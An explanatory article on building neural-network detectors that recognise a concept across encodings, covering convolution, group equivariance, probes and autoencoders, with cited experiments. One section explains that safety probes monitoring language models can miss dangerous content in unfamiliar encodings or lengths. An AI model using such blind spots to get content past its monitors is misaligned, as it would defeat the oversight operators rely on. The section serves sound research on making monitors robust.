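# Recognising the same concept under different encodings: from translation symmetry in convolutional networks to general detectors

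## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a detector is a function that takes data and indicates whether, or how strongly, a given concept is present. The concept may be as concrete as a dog or as abstract as truth. Data can encode it in different ways, such as a grid of pixels, a string of characters, program code or the internal numbers of a neural network, and a detector trained on one encoding may not work on another. Two fields study this problem. Researchers working on equivariant neural networks build known symmetries into a network's design so that, for example, it treats a rotated image the same way as an upright one. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for the parts that track particular concepts, and must also check whether those parts still track them when the encoding changes.

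A photograph of a dog on a rug, a pencil sketch of the same scene, and the sentence "a dog is lying on a rug" represent the same thing in different encodings. The photograph may hold a million colour values and the sentence about two dozen characters. The sketch is mostly white paper, and its pixels are far closer to those of a cat sketch than to those of the photograph. A detector that fires on all three would have to accept inputs of different kinds and sizes and give the same output for data with no obvious measurement in common, without also firing on the cat sketch. Stating this requirement exactly takes a little algebra, which is easiest to learn when the encodings differ only by a rotation of the picture.

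### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that turns one input into another. For example, one can turn an image clockwise by a quarter-turn (r), a half-turn (r²) or a three-quarter turn (r³), or leave it alone (e). These four transformations form a group, meaning that composing or undoing them always gives a transformation in the set. For instance, r followed by r² gives r³, and r³ undoes r. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) gives the formal definition. A finite group has an associative product, an identity element and an inverse for every element. It acts on a set of inputs when e changes nothing and applying the product gh gives the same result as applying h and then g.

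The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Under quarter-turns, a photograph of a dog has an orbit of four images, while a plain disc in the centre of the frame has an orbit of one. The definition also applies to inputs other than images. Tahmasebi and Weber's main examples are prompts to language models, where renumbering the nodes of a graph changes the text but not the graph. For a graph with 20 nodes, the orbit can contain as many as 20! (about 2 × 10¹⁸) versions of the same problem.

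A transformation is a symmetry only relative to a concept. A half-turn is a symmetry of "dog", since an upside-down dog is still a dog, but not of "dog standing upright".

Many changes of encoding do not form groups. Turning the photograph into a sketch, for example, has no inverse, because it drops the colours and no rule applied to the sketch alone can restore them. Even a set of rotations can fail to form a group. Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, consider turns of up to 90 degrees in either direction, which describe everyday photographs better than the full circle does. Two turns of 60 degrees make a turn of 120, which lies outside the set. The word "orbit" therefore applies only loosely to the photograph and the sentence. We can still require the detector to agree on the two, but the theorems about groups no longer apply automatically.

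### Invariance and equivariance

A detector f is invariant under a group if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the group. Its output is constant along each orbit, so an invariant dog detector gives one score to all four turns of the photograph.

It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g'f(x),

where g' is the matching transformation of the output. Suppose f returns the position of the dog's nose. If the nose lies in the upper left and someone turns the image a quarter-turn clockwise, an equivariant f returns a point in the upper right: the answer has turned with the picture. Invariance, as Wang, Walters and Yu (2022) note in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, is the special case in which g' does nothing. They also point out that a chain of equivariant functions is itself equivariant, which lets designers build the property one layer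 at a time. For functions that only roughly obey the rule they define an equivariance error, the largest gap between f(gx) and g'f(x) over all inputs and transformations.

With a group as small as the quarter-turns, anyone can make an existing detector invariant from the outside, by averaging its scores over the orbit:

F(x) = [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)] / 4.

Replacing x with rx only reorders the four terms, so F(rx) = F(x) for any f. The number of model runs needed grows with the size of the group, and running a model 2 × 10¹⁸ times is infeasible. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that averaging over a random sample of rewritings comes close to the full average, with a sample size proportional to the logarithm of the group's size. This is a strong result, but it requires the group to be specified in advance.

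### What invariance throws away: 6 and 9

If a function has the same value across a whole orbit, its output doesn't show where in the orbit the input was. This hardly matters for detecting dogs, but a half-turn takes a printed 6 to a printed 9. A digit detector f that is invariant under half-turns must therefore satisfy f(6) = f(9), and no amount of training data can make it distinguish the two.

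Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error of an invariant classifier when an orbit contains data with different labels. The classifier does best by giving each orbit the label that most of its data carry, and it gets everything else in the orbit wrong. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the images, and at least half of them are misclassified, so the total error is at least 10%. They then trained two networks on printed digits, one invariant under quarter-turns and mirror flips and the other an ordinary convolutional network. The invariant network got 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s right, against 95% and 96% for the ordinary one, and did about as well or slightly better on the other digits. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% was above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, and they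 think this is probably because in some fonts a turned 9 is not quite a 6. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, and the loss there was small. But a handwritten 2 flipped top to bottom looks much like a 5, and accuracy on 2s fell from 99% to 92%.

A symmetry can also be idle, meaning that the transformed inputs never occur. For example, a classifier may be invariant to turning a 4 on its side, but the result is not a digit and never appears in the data. Idle symmetries are often harmless, but they can hurt performance. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, on a table whose two sides were different shades of grey. Mirror images of these scenes never arose. A controller with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded only 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for one without it, because the symmetric controller could tell which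 side was left only from the greys.

An equivariant stage keeps more information than an invariant one. If it outputs "closed loop, tail pointing up" for a 6, it will output "closed loop, tail pointing down" for a 9, and a later stage can use the difference unless it ignores direction. In a fully rotation-equivariant network, later stages do tend to ignore direction. According to *RECON* (2025), a paper on discovering symmetries from data, such networks map 6 and 9 to equivalent representations, which makes the two digits hard to separate in downstream tasks.

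The same loss can occur inside a single object. If a network detects each eye and the mouth separately, regardless of position and rotation, it may score a face with its parts turned and scattered the same as an intact one. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) illustrates this danger with a picture of such a face. In the paper's tests on rotated digits, however, adding orientation information back did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it could already be inferred from the layout of the features. How much invariance reduces accuracy depends on the task and has to be tested.

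### Detectors inside trained networks

The digit networks above had labels for exactly what they were meant to report. Interpretability researchers more often want a detector for something that a network represents internally but was not trained to report. They work from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A feature is a direction or unit among these activations whose activity tracks a concept.

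The simplest way to find one is a linear probe, a small classifier fitted to activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who applied it to image-recognition networks. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements with the labels true and false, runs each through the network, and records the activation vector x at some chosen layer. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that

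σ(w·x + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The vector w is the feature's direction, and the probe fires when the result exceeds a threshold. For longer texts, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version that averages w·x over all the tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text. Probes are cheap, since the network has to compute the activations anyway.

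A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples and no concept chosen in advance, whereas a probe needs both. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each x from only a few nonzero entries. Researchers then look at the inputs that make an entry active and try to name what those inputs share. If an entry is active on text about dogs and on little else, it is a candidate dog feature.

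With either method, the concept is encoded twice before it reaches the detector, first as text or an image and then as activations. A probe fitted to English statements will work on French ones only if the network happens to place a statement and its translation on the same side of the boundary that w defines. The fitting procedure does not enforce this. A sparse autoencoder has a similar weakness, because researchers name its entries based on the inputs they looked at.

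### Can one attach symmetries to any detector?

Convolutional networks guarantee recognition under one family of transformations, shifts in position. They apply the same learned detector at every position in the image, so a dog detector still responds when the dog moves. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (September 2025), the AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis asked for a generalisation, a broad "suite of symmetries" that could be attached to the inputs of any learned detector, whatever its concept. His long list of cases to cover includes one event seen directly, heard, described aloud or reported in a news article; one function written in several programming languages; a human mind moved from neurons to a computer; and a message in plain text alongside its ciphertext and key. He calls the ability "truesight" and wants it to be zero-shot, meaning that the detector should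 recognise a known concept the first time it appears in a new encoding, without retraining.

Ruthenis concedes that this is impossible in full generality, but hopes to make progress because some transformations are more likely than others. In *Research Agenda* (2025), his overview of the project, he describes the idea as being at "the pre-formalization stage". The analogy with convolutional networks is good but imperfect, because nobody has a list of the transformations that lead from an event to the news articles about it. The designer of a convolutional network knows every shift of an image in advance and can list them all.

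His own goal is to build a model of the world that people can read like a large codebase. Learning a concept takes many samples, which come in different encodings, so the learning process has to recognise them as samples of the same concept.

Interpretability researchers have a more immediate reason to want such detectors. If a probe that monitors a language model for dangerous content flags nothing, the content may be absent, or it may be in an encoding that the probe does not cover. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so an operator who treats it as a sign of safety may miss dangerous content. This is a practical worry, since Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed those probes, found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. That is a similar kind of failure, though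 it comes from a change in length rather than encoding.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect medical statements in textbook prose, then reworded the statements as patients, clinicians or internet users might put them. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a correct statement outscores an incorrect one, fell by about 0.10, so the incorrect statement scored higher in roughly ten more pairs out of every hundred. Mishra et al. reasonably call this "largely robust", but moving to a different set of exam questions lowered AUROC by up to 0.21, and they do not regard such probes as a standalone safety check. A probe that ranks statements well also needs a threshold before it can serve as an alarm, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled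 Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another.

More testing in the familiar encoding will not expose the problem. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this for language models. Two models can give the same responses to a prompt's original wording but reach different decisions when their responses are averaged over rewritings of it, so repeating the original prompt can never distinguish them. Finding out how a detector behaves on other encodings requires testing it on them, or building it so that its outputs agree across encodings.

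What a builder can guarantee for a concept depends on which transformations are allowed, who supplies them, and what fails when they don't match the transformations that occur in the world. With too few transformations, the detector misses instances of its concept, and with too many it treats 6 and 9 as the same. In the extreme case, a detector invariant under every possible rearrangement of its inputs must be a constant. A designer usually fixes the group before training, but Romero and Lohit built networks that learn from the data which part of a group to use. These networks kept full rotation symmetry where it helped and dropped it for 6 and 9. If the supplied transformations are the wrong ones, the detector may fail to fire, fire on the wrong thing, or need too much computation to run.

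## A shifted image: how convolution builds in translation

Convolutional networks get their guarantee for shifts from the convolutional layer, which uses the same few weights, known as a filter, to compute every entry of its output. For a one-dimensional image, a strip of pixels x[1], x[2] and so on, the formula is

y[i] = Σⱼ w[j] x[i + j],

where j runs from 0 to one less than the length of the filter. The layer places the filter at position i, multiplies each pixel under it by the matching weight, adds the products, and moves on to the next position. (Convolution in mathematics also reverses the filter, which makes no difference when the weights are learned.)

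Suppose white pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0, and the filter is w = (1, 1), so y[i] = x[i] + x[i + 1]. The strip wraps round, so the eighth pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first pixel.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
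| Output for shifted input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the white pixels one step to the right moves the whole output one step to the right. If the layer then subtracts 1 everywhere and replaces negative numbers with 0, the 2 becomes 1 and every other number becomes 0. This makes the layer a detector for two adjacent white pixels. Two white pixels with a gap between them never produce a sum above 1, so the output is 0 everywhere.

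The proof for any filter is short. Write S for the one-step shift, so that (Sx)[i] = x[i − 1]. Then

(w * Sx)[i] = Σⱼ w[j] x[i + j − 1] = (w * x)[i − 1].

The left side is the output for the shifted strip, and the right side is the original output, shifted. This is the equivariance rule f(gx) = g'f(x), with the same shift on both sides. It holds because the weight w[j] does not depend on the position i. It also holds for longer shifts, which are repetitions of S. Subtracting a constant or replacing negative numbers with zero at every position preserves the rule, so a stack of such layers is equivariant too.

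### Fewer weights and fewer examples

A dense layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, so going from a 28×28 image to a 28×28 map takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A 5×5 convolutional filter has 25 weights, however large the image is. Practical layers use many filters, but even 64 of them need only 1,600 weights for a greyscale image.

Sharing also changes what the network learns from each example. During training, the update to a weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If a digit sits in the top left corner of a black canvas, the first-layer weights of a dense network that are attached to the bottom right get no update at all, since their pixels are 0. In a convolutional layer, the gradient of the training error L for one weight adds up contributions from every position:

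∂L/∂w[j] = Σᵢ (∂L/∂y[i]) x[i + j].

Training on a stroke in the top left of an image adjusts the same 25 filter weights that the layer applies in the bottom right, so what the filter learns at one position applies at every position.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, turned this intuition into theorems. A wide enough dense network can reproduce any convolutional one by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest equal, so the difference must come from how the networks learn. In one of their tasks, which is almost the example above, a network is given a strip of d pixels, two of them white, and must decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. With the usual training methods and random starting weights, a dense network needs at least d/10 examples to bring its average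 error down to a quarter. A two-layer convolutional network needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors, with probability 1 − δ. For a strip of 1,000 pixels, the dense network needs at least 100 examples, while the convolutional network needs at most 9 for 99% confidence, and 9 would still be enough for a strip of a million pixels.

The proof uses a symmetry of the dense network's training. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change the trained network's predictions, because nothing in its design specifies which pixels are neighbours. Suppose the test image has pixels 500 and 501 lit, and no training image has pixel 501 or 502 lit. Swapping pixels 501 and 502 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test image's adjacent pair into a pair with a gap. The network therefore makes the same prediction for both images, although their labels differ.

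Li and colleagues also found a larger gap on a task where the network must decide whether the first half of a list of random numbers has a larger sum of squares than the second. The number of examples a dense network needs under plain gradient descent grows with the square of the input's length, while the number a convolutional network needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length. For Adam, a popular adaptive training method, they prove only the weaker, linear gap. These proofs show that the saving can grow without limit as images get larger, but the tasks are artificial, chosen to make a proof possible, so the results don't measure how many fewer photographs a convolutional network needs.

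### Where the design came from

Around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built shared detectors into the neocognitron, a self-organising network for recognising characters. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) quotes his stated aim that the response of the last layer is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all". He showed experimentally that the output stayed the same when characters were moved, resized or slightly deformed, including characters the network had not seen in training. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues, inspired by this design, used backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through many layers, to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes.

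Two regularities of images justify the choice. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same edge, stroke or texture, so a small filter can detect something meaningful. An edge or an eye also looks much the same wherever it falls in the frame, so a filter that is useful in one place will be useful elsewhere. Objects can still be more common in some positions than in others. Photographers usually put their subjects in the middle, and Azulay and Weiss found that nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, appear in centred close-ups of the face. A network trained on ImageNet therefore gets few examples of terriers in the corner of the frame, although the correct label is the same there.

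### Pooling and its failures

Convolution alone gives equivariance, meaning that when the dog moves, the peak in the output moves with it. To detect whether there is a dog anywhere in the image, the network needs an output that stays the same when the dog moves. Pooling is meant to provide this by replacing groups of neighbouring outputs with their average or maximum. In the extreme case, global pooling adds up the whole map. A shift only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total does not change. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network made only of full-resolution convolutions followed by global pooling is invariant to shifts of any pattern, even one unlike the training data. When they trained such a network on small images, it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as an ordinary one, at roughly 80%.

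Most practical networks downsample instead, for example by keeping only every second output, because keeping every layer at full resolution takes a lot of computation. In the strip above, the adjacent-pixel detector has its single 1 at position 3, or at position 4 after the shift. If the next layer keeps only the odd positions, the total is 1 before the shift and 0 after it, so the shifted pattern goes undetected. A shift of two steps would have left the total at 1. In general, the guarantee holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total downsampling factor. For InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier with a factor of about 60 in each direction, it holds for about one shift in 3,600.

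The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before downsampling. The sampling theorem says that samples determine a signal if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation, and blurring removes oscillations too fast for the sampling rate. Neural networks lose part of this benefit because operations such as setting negative numbers to zero bring fast oscillations back. Azulay and Weiss give a small example. Blurring a single white pixel with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the pixel first moves one step, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the shift does not change the total. But if the next layer passes only values above 5, it passes nothing from the first result and the 6 from the second.

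Image borders also break equivariance. The proof assumed a strip that wraps round, but most networks surround the image with zeros. A filter that responds to a step from dark to light will then fire along the left edge of any bright picture, and later layers can use that response to work out absolute position. Kayhan and van Gemert showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that convolutional networks learn filters that use the border to respond only at particular places.

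Many classic designs, such as VGG16, end in dense layers rather than global pooling. The features in the last convolutional map still shift with the object, but the dense layers have separate weights for each position on the map, so what they learn about an object on the left does not carry over to the same object on the right.

### What the classic networks did when objects moved

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested how much invariance remains after these leaks. They resized images of digits, Japanese characters, clothes and rendered 3D objects to 50×50 pixels and placed each one halfway up the left side of a black 224×224 canvas. They trained seven convolutional networks on these images until each network got at least 95% right, then tested them on the same items scattered over the whole canvas. Because the items were the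 same, any loss of accuracy had to come from the change of position.

Of the networks that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 did consistently well. AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance on every dataset. Two variants intended to help, one that blurs before downsampling and one that pads the borders differently, did only slightly better than the original. Replacing VGG16's final dense layers with global pooling raised its accuracy to about 98%, as the theory predicts. ResNet-50 already has global pooling but still failed. Its accuracy rose and fell across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, a typical sign of downsampling.

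Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case. In a separate test, a pretrained VGG16 learned 26 handwritten letters at one spot and then recognised 84% of them across the canvas, against 5% for an untrained network and 3.8% for guessing. ImageNet training includes random crops, so objects appear in many positions. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this was enough to produce the improvement, and they confirmed it by pretraining networks on simple items scattered over the canvas. These networks then gave similar internal representations to shifted copies of items from datasets they had not been trained on. Their similarity scores averaged 0.83, while untrained networks mostly scored below 0.2.

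The learned invariance had limits. When each letter appeared in only one part of the canvas during training, VGG16 recognised it only there, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. Further training could also damage invariance that a network already had. Networks trained on 3D objects in all positions, and then on the same objects in one position, dropped from at least 95% to about 80% when the objects moved again. A network cannot lose a weight-sharing rule in this way, because training cannot change the rule.

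Azulay and Weiss tested much smaller shifts. They moved each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, an imperceptible change, and counted how often the top answers of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed. They did not search for shifts that would change the answer. When they moved a crop within the photograph, which resembles the training procedure, the answer changed for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background, the answer changed for 11% to 29%.

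They concluded that training on shifted copies teaches invariance mainly for images like those in the training set. Photographs that closely resembled the training data hardly ever changed label, while the least typical ones did so nearly 30% of the time, even under the milder cropping test. Biscione and Bowers found that their networks' invariance carried over to new datasets, and Kauderer-Abrams found in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) that shifted training data mattered more than any choice of architecture. These findings are compatible with the first, despite the apparent conflict, because the studies measured different things. Learned invariance holds on average, so a network can recognise most objects in most places and still change its answer on a borderline photograph when the image shifts by one pixel.

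### Shift invariance in current vision models

Newer models trained on far more images are still sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested two large models, OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. For each test photograph, they used the model's internal representation to find the most similar of 1,300 other images in the same class. For about 40% of photographs, at least one shift of a single pixel changed the match. The class labels were much more stable. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change only about 7% of them. A detector that reads a model's internal representation may therefore be less stable than the model's class labels.

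The shifts imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters on the other side. Networks with built-in guarantees are usually designed for cyclic shifts, where the column that leaves on the right comes back on the left. One such network was fully consistent under cyclic shifts, but a one-pixel camera shift could change its match for about a tenth of the images.

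Some inconsistency under camera shifts is unavoidable. Any two photographs can be placed side by side to make a panorama, and a frame can slide across it one pixel at a time from the first photograph to the second. Each step is a legitimate camera shift, so a detector whose output never changed under such steps would have to give every photograph the same score. Unlike cyclic shifts, camera shifts do not form a group acting on the image, because the pixels that leave the frame cannot be recovered. At best, a detector's output rarely changes while the object remains in view.

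Shifman and Weiss came close to this without any retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop. When the camera shifts slightly, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels. The formula doesn't need to find the object, and even a random filter works. For DINOv2, the share of images whose match could change with a one-pixel shift fell from 38% to about 5%, while accuracy fell from 84% to 82–83%. This is a form of canonicalisation, or putting an input into a standard form before passing it to the detector.

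DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that has displaced convolutional ones in many vision tasks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector. Its attention layers then update each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. Attention ignores the order of the patches, so designers add a position code to each vector, which ties it to an absolute place. Removing the position codes alone would not restore equivariance, because a shift of a few pixels also changes the contents of every patch.

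Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt a transformer to remove both problems. They dropped the position codes, replaced the abrupt cutting into patches with a series of small convolutions, and filtered out fast oscillations before each downsampling. They also used a type of attention whose mixing weights come from sums over all positions,

M[a, b] = Σₙ K[n, a] Q[n, b],

where n is the position and K and Q hold numbers that the layer computes from each patch with shared weights. A cyclic shift reorders the terms and leaves M unchanged, just as in global pooling. The layer then applies M to a third set of numbers that moves with the image, so the output moves with it too. The effect on ImageNet was large, and accuracy on unshifted images hardly changed:

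| Network | Accuracy | Answers unchanged by a random cyclic shift | Accuracy under the worst cyclic shift of up to 6 pixels each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| Small transformer, rebuilt | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |
| Tiny transformer, original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Tiny transformer, rebuilt | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |

The rebuilt network was also more robust than several other transformers to camera-like shifts, for which its invariance is not guaranteed. Training time rose from 69 to 487 hours on the same machine, mostly because of the extra filtering. Using polynomials for the network's nonlinear steps would have made the invariance mathematically exact, but this reduced accuracy so much that Michaeli and Soudry settled for nearly exact invariance.

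Learned invariance is good enough for some purposes. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a linear probe on DINOv2's features labelled each region of an image by the kind of object it showed. Shifting the image cyclically barely changed the probe's score, from 0.762 to 0.760 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while rotating it by 90 degrees lowered the score to 0.456. DINOv2's features still contain traces of position, but the probe learns to ignore them when it has enough labelled images. According to the paper, these traces cause problems where labels are scarce, as in materials science.

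360-degree panoramas are a rare case in which cyclic shifts occur in practice, because the left edge joins the right. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of CLIP gave a panorama nearly the same score after it was shifted by distances not used in training.

Models that answer questions about images are less stable. According to *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, often failed after shifts of only a few pixels. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examined smaller open models and found that, for several kinds of small image change, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers at least as often as one with 2 billion, although larger models tend to be more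 accurate on unaltered images.

Azulay and Weiss caution, however, that strict invariance may lower accuracy on datasets where position is informative, as when photographers centre their subjects. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) makes the degree of invariance adjustable by adding the position code back to Michaeli and Soudry's transformer, multiplied by a scaling factor. When the factor is zero, the network keeps its built-in invariance. At larger values, its output can depend on where in the frame an object lies.

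## A rotated image: extending convolution to other symmetries

An ordinary convolutional network is not guaranteed to recognise a rotated pattern. Its filters slide across the image but keep their orientation, so a filter that responds to vertical edges misses the same edges after a quarter-turn makes them horizontal. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extends weight sharing from shifts to rotations and reflections. It starts from the fact that running a filter over a turned image gives the same result as turning the filter the opposite way, running it over the original image, and then turning the output. A layer can therefore handle quarter-turns if it contains all four orientations of every filter.

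### Four copies of each filter

Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and the layer replaces negative results with 0. The filter responds wherever dark changes to light from left to right, as on the left side of a white square on a black background. Turning the filter clockwise gives three more filters, which respond to the top, right and bottom sides. The layer runs all four over the image and stores the results in four maps, numbered 0 to 3.

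If we now turn the image a quarter-turn clockwise, the response to the square's left side turns with it. Because that side is now on top, the response also moves from map 0 to map 1. The other responses also move on by one map, with those in map 3 going to map 0. In the equivariance rule f(gx) = g'f(x), the output transformation g' therefore both turns the maps and reorders them.

The next layer has to follow the same rule. Its filters each have four planes of weights, one for each map. To detect the top left corner of a square, a filter could have a positive weight in plane 0 just below the corner, for the left side, and another in plane 1 just to the right of the corner, for the top side. Turning this filter means turning every plane and moving it to the next position in the order. The weights end up in plane 1, to the left of the corner, and in plane 2, below it, which is the arrangement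 needed to detect a top right corner. If the designer turned the planes but left them in their old order, the filter would look for a left side that runs horizontally. Such mistakes are easy to make. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, mention many conversations in 2012 in which researchers at a whiteboard got the interaction of rotated and shifted features wrong.

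The formula takes care of this automatically. Write g for any combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. These combinations form a group, and the first layer computes

y(g) = Σₚ x(p) w(g⁻¹p),

where p runs over the pixels. Every later layer computes

z(g) = Σₕ y(h) w(g⁻¹h),

where h runs over the whole group, which means every position in each of the four maps. (The full version also adds up over the different features in a layer.) The weight depends only on g⁻¹h, the position and orientation of h as seen from g. In an ordinary convolution, similarly, the weight depends only on where one pixel lies relative to another.

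The proof of equivariance is almost the same as for shifts. Transforming y by some u in the group gives the function y(u⁻¹h). Putting this into the formula and renaming h as uk gives

Σₕ y(u⁻¹h) w(g⁻¹h) = Σₖ y(k) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = z(u⁻¹g),

which is the original output transformed by u. Setting negative numbers to zero preserves the rule, so designers can stack as many of these layers as they like. Taking the maximum over the four maps at the end removes the orientation and makes the result invariant.

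Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits rotated by random angles, with 10,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. They replaced the convolutions in a seven-layer network with group convolutions and halved the number of filters per layer from 20 to 10. This kept the number of weights about the same, because each filter now had four planes.

| Network | Error on rotated digits |
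|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 5.03% |
| Best earlier method | 3.98% |
| Group convolution, maximum over rotations after every layer | 3.21% |
| Group convolution, maximum over rotations only at the end | 2.28% |

The guarantee covers only quarter-turns, so the network still had to learn the angles in between from the data. Taking the maximum after every layer made the result nearly a percentage point worse, probably because it discards the orientation of each part too early, as in the example of the face with scattered parts.

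More surprisingly, the method also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which objects usually appear upright. Building quarter-turns and mirror images into a 44-layer network reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. One likely reason is that edges and textures occur at all angles even in upright objects. When the training set also included mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the error fell by less, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

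The method takes extra computation because the layer has to run each rotated copy of a filter as if it were a separate filter. Cohen and Welling warn that listing all the transformations in a large group may not be feasible.

### Why equivariant layers have to share weights

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that, under certain conditions, a linear layer is equivariant to a group exactly when it is a group convolution, in a slightly generalised sense. Under those conditions, no other kind of linear layer can achieve equivariance.

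The conditions are fairly mild. The group must be compact, which includes every finite group and all rotations of a circle or a sphere. Each layer must consist of a linear step followed by a function that acts on each number separately. The group must also be able to move any position in a layer to any other in that layer. Shifts of an infinite plane do not form a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis covers them with small modifications. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) gives a different proof, starting from Fourier analysis.

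When a finite group simply rearranges the inputs and outputs, the reason takes only a few lines. Write the layer as y[i] = Σⱼ W[i, j] x[j], with a separate weight for every pair of positions. Suppose g moves the number at position j to position gj. After the move, the output at gi is Σⱼ W[gi, gj] x[j]. Equivariance requires this to equal the old output at i, which is Σⱼ W[i, j] x[j]. The two sums agree for every input x only if

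W[gi, gj] = W[i, j].

So the layer must use the same weight for any two pairs of positions that the group can map to each other. For cyclic shifts of a strip, the weight then depends only on the offset from i to j, which makes the layer an ordinary convolution. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos worked out this rule for any finite group that permutes the inputs and outputs in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017).

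The larger the group, the fewer weights remain free. For a layer with 8 inputs and 8 outputs, the numbers are:

| Required symmetry | Independent weights |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Cyclic shifts | 8 |
| Cyclic shifts and reversal | 5 |
| Every reordering | 2 |

If every reordering of the inputs counts as a symmetry, each output of a linear layer can only be one weight times the corresponding input plus another weight times the sum of the other inputs. Such a layer suits an unordered set of objects but is useless for an image, where the arrangement of the pixels matters.

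To apply the theorem and the rule, a designer names the group, writes down how each of its members acts on the input and the output, and shares weights between all pairs of positions that the group connects. The group can act differently on the output than on the input. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a layer whose output shifts when the image shifts but stays the same when the image is flipped vertically. Kondor and Trivedi apply the theory to images on a sphere, where the group consists of rotations in space, and to graphs, where it consists of all the ways to renumber the nodes.

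Their theorem assumes that every layer is equivariant and has a linear step, so it does not rule out some other methods. Averaging a detector's scores over an orbit makes the final output invariant even if the layers are not equivariant. The attention layers in Michaeli and Soudry's shift-equivariant transformer are not linear, because they multiply together numbers computed from the input.

Part of the benefit of weight sharing may have little to do with symmetry. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the gap between training and test error for networks with one hidden layer. Some non-equivariant ways of sharing weights gave bounds similar to those for equivariant layers. These are bounds rather than measured errors, and non-equivariant sharing does not guarantee that a detector will still fire when its input is transformed.

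### What the recipe requires

Four conditions have to hold before a designer can use the recipe.

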